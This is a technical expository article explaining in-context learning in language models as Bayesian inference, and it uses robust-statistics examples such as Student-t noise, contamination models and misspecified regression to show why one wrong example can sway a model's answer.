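# In-context learning as Bayesian inference with a wrong model of its examples

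## How examples in a prompt can act as Bayesian evidence

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network, usually a language model, to take up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The term became common with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Many researchers describe the ability as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about which task the prompt poses and the answer reflects a belief updated on that evidence. This description fits many experiments, but it doesn't easily explain why a single wrong example among many right ones can change a language model's answer. A Bayesian who allows for occasional errors would rarely change an answer for that reason. One proposed explanation is that the network does update as a Bayesian would, but its model of the examples gives too little probability to mistakes.

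*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates in-context learning with a short prompt that contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't name the task, and "a physicist" would be just as true. Only the two completed lines, the examples, indicate that the unfinished line, the query, should end with a nationality.

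### Prior, likelihood and forecast

Suppose a machine has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. It picks a coin at random and flips that coin for a whole sequence. The prior is the probability of each coin before any flips, here 1/2. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis, here a choice of coin, gives to the observed data. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, it is 4/27 under the coin that favours heads and 2/27 under the other. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the coin that favours heads a probability of 2/3. The probability that the next flip lands heads is an average over both coins, weighted by these new probabilities: 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Statisticians call such an average the posterior predictive.

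In a prompt, tasks take the place of coins. Write D for the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), x for the query, y for its output and θ for a possible task. Then

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D), where

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(y₁ | x₁, θ) · … · p(yₙ | xₙ, θ).

With a continuous range of tasks, an integral replaces the sum. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that the formula needs two separate ingredients, the prior p(θ) and the likelihood p(y | x, θ). The likelihood covers errors, including how often a prompt for the nationality task will give the wrong nationality. The formula multiplies together one likelihood factor per example, so a task under which errors are nearly impossible loses almost all its weight at the first error.

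The product form assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Coin flips are exchangeable, for example, since heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recall the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that any process exchangeable at every length can be described as a random draw of a hidden distribution followed by independent draws from that distribution. A hidden task with independent examples is therefore a natural description wherever order does not matter.

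### Why log loss pushes a network towards Bayes

Training can lead a language model to make Bayesian predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. It adjusts the weights to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. Suppose a network trains on sequences from the two-coin machine without being told which coin produced each one. Of the sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, 5/9 continue with heads. If the network forecasts heads with probability q, its average loss on these sequences is −(5/9) log q − (4/9) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 5/9. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network's forecast toward the training frequency, which equals the posterior predictive probability of heads.

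Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, write out the general argument. Let c stand for everything the network sees before it answers, that is, the examples and the query, and let q(y | c) be its forecast. Training lowers the average of −log q(y | c) over pairs of contexts and answers. One can take this average in two stages, first over the answers that follow a given context and then over contexts. Within the first stage, adding log p(y | c), the logarithm of the true conditional probability, changes nothing about which weights are best, because that term does not depend on the weights. What is left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. So

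average loss of q = average loss of p + average over c of KL( p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) ).

When every training sequence comes from a task drawn at random, p(y | c) is the posterior predictive for that mixture of tasks. Any loss above the minimum then measures, in bits, how far the network is from Bayesian prediction. The network reaches the minimum only with unlimited data, enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, and an optimiser that finds it.

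Small networks come close to exact Bayesian prediction. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias between zero and one. They then tested both on the same sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total log loss of the network with the narrower training was 2.293 bits lower than the other's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors.

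### The claim for language models

Web text isn't labeled with the task that produced it, so going from coins to language models requires an assumption about how documents arise. Xie and colleagues assume that each document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, where a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. The training distribution is a mixture of these models, weighted by a prior over concepts. To predict the next token well, a network must infer the concept from the text so far, and it can then use the same inference on a prompt.

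Prompts do not look like these documents. A biography goes on from nationality to occupation, while the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which hardly ever happens in the training text. Every join between two examples therefore adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that inference can identify the true concept despite this. Suppose the tokens inside an average example favour the true concept over any rival by more than the separator and the start of the example can distort the comparison. Each rival's weight relative to the true concept then shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and in the limit the most probable answer under the training distribution is the right one. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

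The proof assumes that the network matches the training distribution exactly, that the prior includes the prompt's concept, and that this concept generates every example. The prompt can differ from the training distribution only in the transitions between examples. The theorem therefore covers unusual outputs if they occur as often as the concept would produce them, but it doesn't cover examples that someone has mislabelled.

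Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on roughly 10 million tokens from five artificial concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the models had trained on a single concept, and in-context learning failed on prompts from concepts absent from the training data. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. That alone does not refute the Bayesian reading, because the probability of tokens from a hidden Markov model depends on their order, so even an exact Bayesian predictor might respond slightly to order.

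The outputs are only part of the evidence in a prompt. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on this framework describes experiments in which researchers replaced every output with a random pick from the possible answers. The accuracy of 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, dropped only slightly. According to the post, the inputs, the format and the set of possible answers were still enough to identify a task from the model's training. If so, the effect of wrong examples should vary with the task and be greatest where the outputs are the only clue to it.

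### Networks fitted to a chosen prior

One has to guess at the mixture in web text, but in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) chose it themselves. Their prior-data fitted networks train only on artificial data. A program draws a random task, such as a smooth curve, and then draws input-output pairs from it. The network receives some of the pairs as context, and its weights are updated to reduce log loss on the held-out outputs. This repeats many times, with a new dataset each time. After training, a user can give the network a real dataset and a query, and get an approximate posterior predictive distribution in one forward pass.

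A prior-data fitted network performs amortised inference, which means it does most of the computation once, during training. Conventional methods instead restart their sampling or optimisation for each dataset, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains. Müller and colleagues tested the network on Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which the exact answer is available, and found its forecasts virtually indistinguishable from that answer. On a harder version without a closed-form answer, the network approximated the correct answer more closely than either of two standard methods and ran over 200 times faster than the quicker of them.

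In this literature, "the prior" means the entire program that generates the training data, including any noise it adds to the outputs. The program therefore determines both the prior and the likelihood, and training builds both into the network's weights, where, as Zhu and colleagues complain, a user cannot adjust them. This is useful for studying errors. If the program never produces a mislabelled example, the likelihood it defines does not allow for one. A researcher can add gross errors to the program, train again, and see whether the new network discounts them.

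### Three ways the account can fail

A forecast can go wrong because the true task is missing from the prior. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter describe a fair coin and a Bayesian who considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6. After a few flips the forecast is close to one half, since the two hypotheses average out near it, but more flips make it worse. With equal numbers of heads and tails, each flip multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by about 1.07 on average. After a hundred flips the odds are near 800 to 1, and the Bayesian is highly confident in the wrong value of 0.6. It is hard to tell how often language models are in this position. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on artificial concepts left out of their training, yet GPT-3 learned an odd mapping from sports to animals almost perfectly, according to the Stanford AI Lab. The lab suggests that a model may assemble a new task from familiar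 operations such as copying and swapping, in which case the task was not really missing from the prior.

The forecast can fail even when the prior contains the right task, because the likelihood doesn't allow for the errors that occur in the examples. If someone mistakenly types "Indian" after Einstein's name, the typo counts as evidence against the nationality task, even though that task is correct. Statisticians call a Bayesian model misspecified when none of its hypotheses describes how the data really arise, which covers both this case and that of a missing task. The training data need more tasks if a task is missing, but if only the errors are missing, they need the same tasks with some of the examples corrupted.

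Finally, the network may not follow Bayes' rule at all. Aswadi and colleagues reproduce a well-known case in which a transformer trains on a fixed list of tasks. The best forecast for its training data assumes that each new prompt comes from the list. As the list grows, the transformer shifts to forecasts that suit the wider distribution from which the listed tasks came, even though this gives a somewhat higher training loss. This departure from Bayes' rule is useful, but others are simply limits of the architecture. Müller and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a transformer without information about position cannot count identical inputs, so it cannot compute any posterior that depends on such a count. Most language models do encode position, and this can make the order of examples matter when it should not. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation,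 not in Realization*, report that transformers systematically violate the martingale property, a consistency condition for Bayesian updating on exchangeable data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had devised tests for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A network that does not follow Bayes' rule could overreact to a wrong example for reasons unrelated to a likelihood.

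### Prompts that training almost never produces

The log-loss argument has a gap for contexts with wrong examples, which are rare or absent in training. The loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in training. The network's answer therefore has almost no effect on the loss in a context that occurs once in a billion sequences, and no effect in one that never occurs, where the posterior predictive is also undefined.

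*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, proves a version of this point for the hidden Markov mixture of Xie and colleagues. It shows that a distribution can be arbitrarily close to the mixture in Kullback–Leibler divergence and still give the wrong answer to a sufficiently long prompt. The proof constructs such a distribution by copying the mixture everywhere except on the few sequences that end in such a prompt, where it swaps the probabilities of the two leading answers. Long prompts are so improbable under the mixture that the swap adds almost nothing to the divergence.

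They also show the effect in trained networks. Their transformer learned sequences of a's followed by an equal number of b's, and then had to continue strings such as "abaa", which no legal sequence contains. It still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of cases. Two more transformers, given extra training either for or against this behavior, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on the illegal strings. The results of Xie and colleagues contain a milder sign that models with similar loss can behave differently. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and answered 81% of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM had a loss of 1.35 and answered 96% correctly.

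The research note *A Research Question* illustrates the problem with the two coins from above. A network is trained on sequences in which heads come up either one third or two thirds of the time, then tested on a fair coin. An exact Bayesian would do badly on this test. The odds in favor of the two-thirds coin are 2 to the power of heads minus tails, so a lead of ten heads, which is quite ordinary after a hundred fair flips, makes the forecast almost exactly 2/3, and a later run of tails can swing it to 1/3. Training hardly constrains whether the network will do the same, because a sequence of 300 flips with exactly 150 heads turns up about once in a billion training sequences.

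Experiments so far have given mixed results. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences whose symbols each stood for a pair of independent parts, then scrambled the symbols so that the parts were no longer independent. An exact Bayesian predictor with the training assumptions kept losing 2.299 bits per symbol relative to a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer lost 2.309. The transformer had in effect kept to the wrong model, as the Bayesian account requires. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, found that transformers on unfamiliar prompts settled on a single component of the mixture less readily than Bayes' rule would. The networks in the 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues moved away from the posterior as datasets became less probable, and ended up giving roughly the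 output of the nearest example. The results may differ because Feder and Urbanke's forecasts depend largely on counts of familiar symbols, and a rule for turning counts into forecasts may carry over to unusual sequences. A network given an extreme number or an absurd label has no such counts to use.

This limits what one can infer from a network's reaction to an outlier, an observation that the process assumed to generate the others would almost never produce. If some likelihood would make the network's responses Bayesian, one can call it the network's implicit likelihood, although it is not written in the weights. But if training included no outliers, a strong reaction to one may reflect an implicit likelihood that allows too few errors, or it may be an accident of architecture and optimisation that no likelihood describes. Even responses to ordinary prompts can leave the network's assumptions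 uncertain. Aswadi and colleagues construct two priors for a regression problem that give the same average forecast at a query, although one predicts a single cluster of outcomes and the other predicts two, so comparing average forecasts would not distinguish them.

Two measures from robust statistics describe the reaction but not its cause. An influence curve shows how much adding one observation changes an estimate, as a function of that observation's value. The curve is an unbounded straight line for the mean but levels off for the median. The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted observations that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. One bad value is enough to do this to the mean, but for the median it takes about half the data. When the outputs are labels, no answer is arbitrarily far from another, so the closest equivalent is the share of wrong examples that reverses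 the answer to the query.

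## One extreme measurement among ten

Suppose a Bayesian measures an unknown quantity θ ten times. Nine measurements are 0 and one is 20. The Bayesian assumes that every measurement equals θ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and starts from a normal prior for θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is then an average of the prior mean and the measurements, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance). All eleven precisions equal 1, so the posterior mean is 20/11, or about 1.8. If the extreme measurement were 100, the posterior mean would be about 9.1. The influence curve is a straight line with a slope of 1/11, so one bad value can move the estimate any distance.

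The posterior standard deviation is 0.30 in both cases, because in this model it depends on the number of measurements, not their values. The Bayesian is therefore confident that θ is close to 1.8, although nine of the ten measurements lie six posterior standard deviations below that value. More data would not help if one measurement in ten were still 20. After a thousand measurements, the posterior mean would be 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

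The trouble comes from the tails of the normal distribution. Its log density falls with the square of the residual r = y − θ, the gap between a measurement y and a proposed value of θ. At θ = 0, the log likelihood of the measurement at 20 is 200 below its maximum. Moving θ to 1.8 raises that log likelihood by about 35 and lowers the combined log density of the prior and the other nine measurements by less than 17. The posterior density at 1.8 is therefore almost 80 million times the density at 0. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that, in general, minus the logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A slight change to a model's tails can therefore lead to a very different conclusion, even if it barely changes the probability of ordinary data.

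### Student-t noise

The classical Bayesian remedy is to replace the normal distribution with one that looks similar in the middle but has heavier tails. The usual choice is the Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

(1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2).

The tails are heavy when ν, the degrees of freedom, is small, and the distribution approaches the normal as ν grows. With ν = 4 and θ = 0, the log likelihood of the measurement at 20 is only 11.5 below its maximum. Moving θ to 1.8 would raise it by about half a unit but lower the combined log likelihood of the other nine measurements by 13.6, so the move that increased the total under normal noise now reduces it.

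A derivative makes the comparison exact. Define the pull of a measurement as the rate at which its log likelihood rises when θ moves towards it. Under normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the pull is simply r, so a measurement twice as far away pulls twice as hard. Under Student-t noise the log likelihood is a constant minus ((ν+1)/2) · log(1 + r²/ν), and differentiating it gives

pull = (ν+1)r / (ν + r²).

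The slope of this curve is (ν+1)(ν − r²)/(ν + r²)², which is positive when r is below √ν and negative when r is above it. The pull therefore peaks at √ν and then falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/r. With ν = 4, the pull peaks at 1.25 when the residual is 2, then falls to 0.25 at a residual of 20 and 0.05 at 100.

The posterior density is highest where the pulls balance. The prior and the nine good measurements pull θ back towards 0, and the outlier pulls it up:

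θ + 9 · 5θ/(4 + θ²) = 5(20 − θ)/(4 + (20 − θ)²).

The solution is θ = 0.020, and numerical integration gives a posterior mean of 0.021. With the outlier at 100, the posterior mean is 0.004. Moving the outlier further away now brings the estimate closer to the one supported by the other nine measurements.

The pull is also the residual times a weight, (ν+1)/(ν + r²). A measurement close to θ has a weight of 1.25 and the one at 20 has a weight of about 0.012, so the outlier counts about a hundredth as much as a good measurement. The weights follow from the distances, so nobody has to decide in advance which measurement is bad.

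A tenth measurement near 2 moves this estimate the most. It brings the posterior mean to 0.11, five times as far as a measurement at 20 does. Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, regard this kind of gradual decline in the influence of more distant measurements as desirable, because a measurement at a moderate distance might be either an outlier or an ordinary error, and it would be wrong to ignore it.

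### Errors from a separate process

Student-t noise treats small and gross errors as draws from one smooth distribution. A contamination model instead assumes that most measurements follow the main process and a small share come from another. The statistician Peter Huber studied this model in 1964. Bhatia, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Robustness*, write it as

z ~ (1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of good data, ε is the share of bad data, and Q can be any distribution at all. Bhatia and colleagues leave Q unspecified and use an algorithm that limits the effect of extreme data points while it samples from the posterior. A Bayesian who wants an explicit likelihood has to choose Q. Suppose that 95% of measurements have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that for the other 5% it is 10.

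If θ is known, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a measurement with residual r belongs to the noisy 5%:

odds = (0.05/0.95) · (1/10) · exp(r²/2 − r²/200).

The factor of 1/10 appears because the wide distribution spreads its probability over a range ten times as large. The probability that the measurement is an outlier is about 4% at a residual of 2. Most of the change from acceptance to rejection happens between 3 and 4, where this probability rises from about 31% to 94%. At 6, the chance that the measurement is ordinary is less than four in a million.

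When θ is unknown, any of the ten measurements might be an outlier, so there are 1,024 combinations to average over. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) fitted such models with the Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing which measurements are outliers, given a value of θ, and drawing a new θ, given those outliers. In this example, combinations in which the measurement at 20 is an outlier have almost all the probability. Its precision drops from 1 to 0.01 in those combinations, and the posterior mean is 0.02, similar to the result with Student-t noise.

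The two models agree less well elsewhere. The table gives the posterior mean of θ when nine measurements are 0 and the tenth varies.

| Tenth measurement | Normal noise | Student-t noise, ν = 4 | Contamination model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

The contamination model accepts a measurement of 2 almost in full and rejects a measurement of 5 almost completely, while Student-t noise partly discounts both. Beyond 5, the estimate under contamination starts to rise again because the model assumes normal noise for outliers too. Their pull is r/100, which is weak but has no upper limit, so a measurement of 1,000 would bring the estimate to about 1. Giving the outliers a heavy-tailed distribution avoids this. In general, a likelihood protects an estimate only against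 errors of roughly the size it allows for.

Robust methods outside Bayesian statistics often go further and cut the pull to exactly zero. Tukey's biweight, a popular example, replaces the log likelihood with a function that is flat beyond a threshold. Gagnon and Desgagné point out that no probability distribution on the real line corresponds to this function, because a density with flat tails cannot integrate to one. A Bayesian whose likelihood comes from a probability distribution can therefore make an outlier's influence small but cannot remove it at any fixed distance.

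This limit sometimes matters in practice. Gagnon and Desgagné reanalysed an experiment that timed how long rats took to pass through a box after different numbers of electric shocks. The dataset is small and has many outliers, none very distant. With normal noise, the fitted line had an intercept of 10.48 and a slope of −0.61. A generalised Bayesian version of Tukey's biweight, which uses a loss function in place of a likelihood, gave 7.91 and −0.41, close to the result with the outliers removed. Student-t noise with ν near 1 did about as well as the biweight, which somewhat surprised Gagnon and Desgagné, but with an even heavier-tailed distribution the fit remained quite sensitive to the outliers. The shape of a distribution near its centre can therefore matter as much as its far tails.

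### When prior and data disagree

In the ten-measurement example, the prior and the nine good measurements agree. With only one measurement, at 20, the prior is the only evidence against it. When both prior and noise are normal, the posterior is centred on 10, which is extremely improbable under both the prior and the measurement. If the noise is Student-t with ν = 4 and the prior stays normal, the posterior peaks at 0.25. Swapping the two distributions moves the peak to 19.75. If both are Student-t, the posterior has two peaks, at 0.2 and 19.8, and its mean of 10 lies between them, where the density is low.

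In 1973 Philip Dawid proved results of this kind for a single measurement that moves further and further from the prior. Under his conditions, if the noise has heavier tails than the prior, the posterior approaches the prior. If the prior has the heavier tails, the posterior approaches the one that the measurement alone would give. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan studied when outliers are rejected within a group of measurements. Student-t noise can lead to rejection, but normal noise never does, however distant the outlier.

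These results describe the limit as the conflict becomes arbitrarily large. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of such work and note that rejection can be partial as well as complete. The proofs they review extend to models with many location parameters and to some with unknown scales, but not to models as complex as those in routine use. A language model's implicit likelihood, if it has one, is even further from the proven cases, so we can use the theorems to decide what to look for in its behaviour, but they don't guarantee anything about it.

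Heavy tails therefore make a learner's estimate easier to move when they are in the prior and harder to move when they are in the likelihood. A heavy-tailed likelihood lets the learner explain surprising data as errors. If the prior is heavy-tailed, strong data can easily override it. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend such priors for clinical trials that draw on earlier trials. If the earlier results turn out to be irrelevant, Bayes' rule discards them automatically, whereas a light-tailed prior continues to pull the estimate, which is why some call it "dogmatic". Gagnon (2021) studies the same remedy for regression.

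A heavy-tailed prior therefore does not protect against a bad measurement. If the Bayesian with ten measurements replaces the normal prior with a Student-t prior and keeps the normal noise, the estimate rises slightly, from 1.82 to 1.88. With the outlier at 100, it rises from 9.09 to 9.95. The change is small because the nine good measurements outweigh the prior. Changing the noise distribution instead of the prior reduces the estimate from 1.82 to 0.02. By analogy, if a language model overreacts to one wrong example among many right ones, the likelihood is a more plausible cause than the prior over tasks.

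Fúquene and colleagues also observe that people may know a lot about where a prior should be centred and how wide it should be, but very little about its tails. The same is true of noise. A hundred measurements without a gross error give a good idea of the typical error, but little idea of whether a gross error would be ten or a thousand times as large.

### A heavy-tailed forecast is not enough

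A learner can forecast the next measurement with a Student-t distribution and still be as sensitive to outliers as one with normal noise. This happens when the noise is normal with an unknown variance that all measurements share. The forecast averages over possible variances, and a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions has heavy tails. Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, use a standard version of this model, in which the forecast is centred on

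(κ₀μ₀ + nȳ) / (κ₀ + n).

Here ȳ is the mean of the n measurements, μ₀ is the prior mean, and κ₀ is the number of measurements the prior counts as. For the ten measurements, setting μ₀ = 0 and κ₀ = 1 again gives a best guess of 20/11, or 9.1 with the outlier at 100. Putting a prior on the variance changes only the width of the forecast, which becomes suitably uncertain, and does not improve the best guess. If both parameters of that prior equal 1, the forecast for an eleventh measurement is a Student-t with 12 degrees of freedom and a scale of about 5.8.

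One can simulate Student-t noise by drawing a new variance for each measurement, then adding normal noise with that variance. A Bayesian who assumes this can infer a large variance for the measurement at 20 and small ones for the other nine. If all ten measurements instead share one variance, the outlier raises it for all of them. Each measurement's pull on the estimate then shrinks by the same factor, and the outlier still pulls in proportion to its distance. Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power below one, also weakens good and bad evidence equally.

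A network whose forecast has heavy tails therefore won't necessarily discount outliers. The forecast might come from noise with a separate variance for each example, or from a single uncertain variance shared by all examples. To distinguish them, one has to change a value in the context and measure how far the centre of the forecast moves.

Yiu and colleagues found a further difficulty when a learner must also decide which process produced the data. Their infinite hidden Markov model sorts a stream of measurements into regimes, such as periods of high and low electricity demand, and can add a new regime when none of the existing ones fits. In the version with unknown variances, the forecast for a new regime has few degrees of freedom, while the forecast for a well-established regime has many. The new regime's forecast therefore has heavier tails, and its advantage in log likelihood grows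 with the logarithm of the outlier's size, so a sufficiently extreme measurement will always look like the start of a new regime. On a standard series of borehole measurements, this version switched regimes and noticeably changed its predictions at a cluster of outliers.

Weighting each measurement separately did not solve this problem. Yiu and colleagues tested a version that multiplies each measurement's log likelihood by 1/(1 + r²/c²), where c is an adjustable constant. This weight has the same form as the Student-t weight and limits how far an outlier can move the parameters of an existing regime. But they proved that an outlier can still have unlimited influence on the choice of regime. In a simulation with three true regimes and 1% extreme outliers, this version created more than 30 spurious regimes.

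The result is relevant to prompts because a language model also has to infer which task it faces. A wrong example might barely change the model's beliefs about how each task works but still shift its belief from one task to another, if the example is far more likely under the second task, even if it is unlikely under both. A limit on the ratio between the probabilities that different tasks give to the same example protects against this shift.

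### The price of heavy tails

A robust model is less efficient when there are no outliers. Student-t noise with ν = 4 reduces the weight of every fairly large residual, including ordinary errors that carry useful information. According to Gagnon and Desgagné, the resulting efficiency is about 90%, so it takes about 11% more clean data to match the precision of a normal model. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, suggested treating rules for discarding outliers as insurance policies rather than significance tests. On that view, the lost efficiency is the premium, and whether the protection is worth it depends on how often gross errors occur and how much damage they do.

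The other drawback of assuming Student-t noise is that the estimate responds more slowly to real surprises. Suppose the measurement at 20 was correct, the first nine came from a faulty instrument, and every later measurement is also 20. Under normal noise, the estimate rises steadily. After k measurements at 20 it is 20k/(k + 10), which is 9.5 when k is nine. Under Student-t noise with the original normal prior, the peak of the posterior is still below 0.6 after 25 measurements at 20, then jumps to about 19.2 after the 26th.

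Most of this delay comes from the prior's thin tails, which make values near 20 almost impossible. If the prior is also a Student-t with ν = 4, it has exactly the same effect as one more measurement at 0. Ten measurements at 20 then produce a tie, and an eleventh moves the odds to roughly 90,000 to 1 in favor of a value near 20. Even so, the learner's estimate stays near 0 until the new measurements outnumber the old, and then it jumps. A learner that should ignore isolated errors but respond quickly to real change may do better with heavy tails in both the prior and the likelihood.

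Yiu and colleagues make a similar compromise in their regime model. They combine the separate weights with a rule that the model may change regime only after a batch of several measurements. In the simulation, this reduced the typical forecast error from 101.7 with the ordinary model to 46.1, but the average delay in detecting a real change rose from 0.2 to 3.4 measurements. On the borehole series, where outliers come in clusters, the tuning procedure selected batches of 21, and the average delay rose from 19 to 78 measurements. For trading data on Microsoft shares, where conditions can change within minutes and outliers are not the main problem, it selected a batch of one, so there was no wait.

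## A regression in which more data make Bayesian updating worse

With one measurement in ten at 20 and the rest at 0, the Bayesian who assumed normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 only became more certain that θ was 2 as the data grew. That value fits neither group of measurements, but it has the lowest average log loss under the assumed noise. The loss is a constant plus half the average squared residual, which is smallest when θ equals the mean of the measurements, here 2.

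### Where a wrong model settles

The same thing happens with other misspecified models. The relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a hypothesis q is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over data from the true distribution p. The hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy also has the lowest average log loss. After n observations, the log odds between two hypotheses are roughly n times the gap between their relative entropies, so the odds in favor of the one with lower relative entropy grow exponentially with n. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that the posterior then concentrates near the hypotheses with the least relative entropy.

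If several hypotheses tie, the posterior may never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave an example in which it has no limit. A Bayesian who faces a fair coin but allows only biases of 1/3 and 2/3 has the same problem. Even without a tie, a wrong model can slow learning down. In the long first version of a paper discussed below, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) consider a coin with a bias of 0.6 and a Bayesian who allows only 0.2 and 0.8. After 50 flips, the worse hypothesis, 0.2, still fits the flips at least as well as 0.8 about one time in ten. If the bias were 0.8, this would happen less than once in 10,000 runs of 50 flips.

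The posterior can also be far too narrow. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), proved that when the model is wrong, a 95% credible interval need not contain its target in 95% of repeated datasets. In the example above, single measurements have a standard deviation of 6, but the model assumes 1. The mean of n measurements therefore varies by about 6/√n between datasets, while the posterior standard deviation is only about 1/√n. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/36 would correct the width, but the interval would still be centred at 2. Jewson notes that with several parameters, a single power cannot in general correct the width for all of them.

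The logarithm makes relative entropy very sensitive to outliers. An event with true probability ε and model probability q contributes ε log(ε/q), which can be large even for a very rare event if q is small enough. If one measurement in a hundred falls 20 standard deviations from the centre of a normal model, it adds about 2 to the average log loss, while moving the centre of a correct normal model by a full standard deviation adds only 0.5. Suppose the other 99% of measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the Bayesian can adjust the model's standard deviation as well as its mean. The closest normal distribution then has a standard deviation of 2.2, so the rare outliers more than double the noise assumed for every measurement.

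### Points that fit too well

Bayesian updating can also go wrong without outliers. Grünwald and van Ommen show this with a simple regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017). They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to normal noise with mean 0. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The true curve is therefore the flat line y = 0.

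The Bayesian considers polynomials of every degree up to 50 and assumes normal noise with an unknown variance that is the same at every x. Only the assumption of equal variance is false. The prior gives substantial weight to the simplest model, which contains the flat line. The flat line, with a noise variance half that of the noisy points, is also the hypothesis closest to the true distribution in relative entropy.

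The exact points, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "in-liers", make the fit worse even though they lie on the true curve. After 100 points, about half of them exact, the posterior mean is a wavy curve that is right at x = 0 and wrong almost everywhere else. As the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree. With only the noisy points, the same Bayesian gets a good fit.

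Their main experiment used 50 independent inputs instead of the powers of x, and only four affected y. About half the points again had zeros for every input and for y. Grünwald and van Ommen report in the longer version that, up to about 100 points, the average squared error was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis. The error was also larger than the posterior implied. The posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the extra inputs made almost no difference.

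Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would never recover. Their experiments cannot prove this, although a proof of permanent failure exists for a related but more artificial classification problem. They chose the data to cause trouble, but the effect persists on a smaller scale when the easy points have a little noise and lie away from the origin.

### Why the complicated curves win

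Bayesian updating normally penalises needless complexity, because a complicated model spreads its probability over many possible datasets. To see why the penalty fails here, write the log loss of a whole model, such as all polynomials of degree 30, as a sum of forecasts:

−log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂ | y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The inputs are omitted for brevity. With equal priors, the model with the lowest total has the highest posterior probability. Each forecast averages all the curves in the model, and this average may not resemble any of them.

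Many exact points at x = 0 force the plausible curves to agree there, so the forecast is narrow. Away from 0 the curves differ, so the averaged forecast is wider. The average can therefore look like a forecast with noise that varies with x, even though every hypothesis assumes the same noise at every x.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a worse curve can have a better log loss. Suppose that, compared with the best single hypothesis, the average over complicated curves halves the standard deviation of the forecast at the exact points. This lowers the log loss by log 2, or 0.69, at each exact point. Suppose the average also raises the squared error at the noisy points by half, with forecasts no wider there than before, and that this raises the log loss by 0.5 at each noisy point. Each pair of one exact and one noisy point then lowers the total log loss by 0.19. After 50 pairs, the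 odds favour the complicated model, whose curve is worse, by about 16,000 to 1.

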